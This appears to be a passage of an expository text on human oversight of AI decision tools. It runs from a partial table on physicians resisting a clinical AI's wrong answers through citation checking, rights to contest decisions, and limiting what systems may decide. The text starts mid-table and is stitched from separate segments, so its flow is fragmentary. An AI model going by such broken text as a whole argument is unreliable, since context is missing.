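| Physician was right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 35% of 23 cases | 92% of 25 cases |

CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians thought its citations supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But a source can seem to support an answer that is wrong for the patient. Checking works best when it settles the question directly, as when someone watches a recommended film. It works poorly for a hidden judgment, such as a prediction that a user is a Republican, because the user may never see it.

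A right to contest a decision helps people who cannot check it themselves. Lipton gives the example of someone who challenges a flawed premise behind a refused loan. With a dense model, correcting one wrong input will rarely change the outcome, even if the complaint is justified. A right to a new decision by someone else is therefore more useful than a right to correct the data. The reviewer should decide before seeing the model's answer, because wrong suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists.

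People can limit what a system may decide without having to explain its individual outputs. A platform could let its recommender order posts but forbid anyone to use the same predictions for hiring or insurance, where a mistake does far more harm than a badly chosen post. Such a limit also loses any accuracy the model would have added. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone was right about twice as often as unaided doctors, so keeping it out of diagnosis would have prevented its errors but led to many more human ones.
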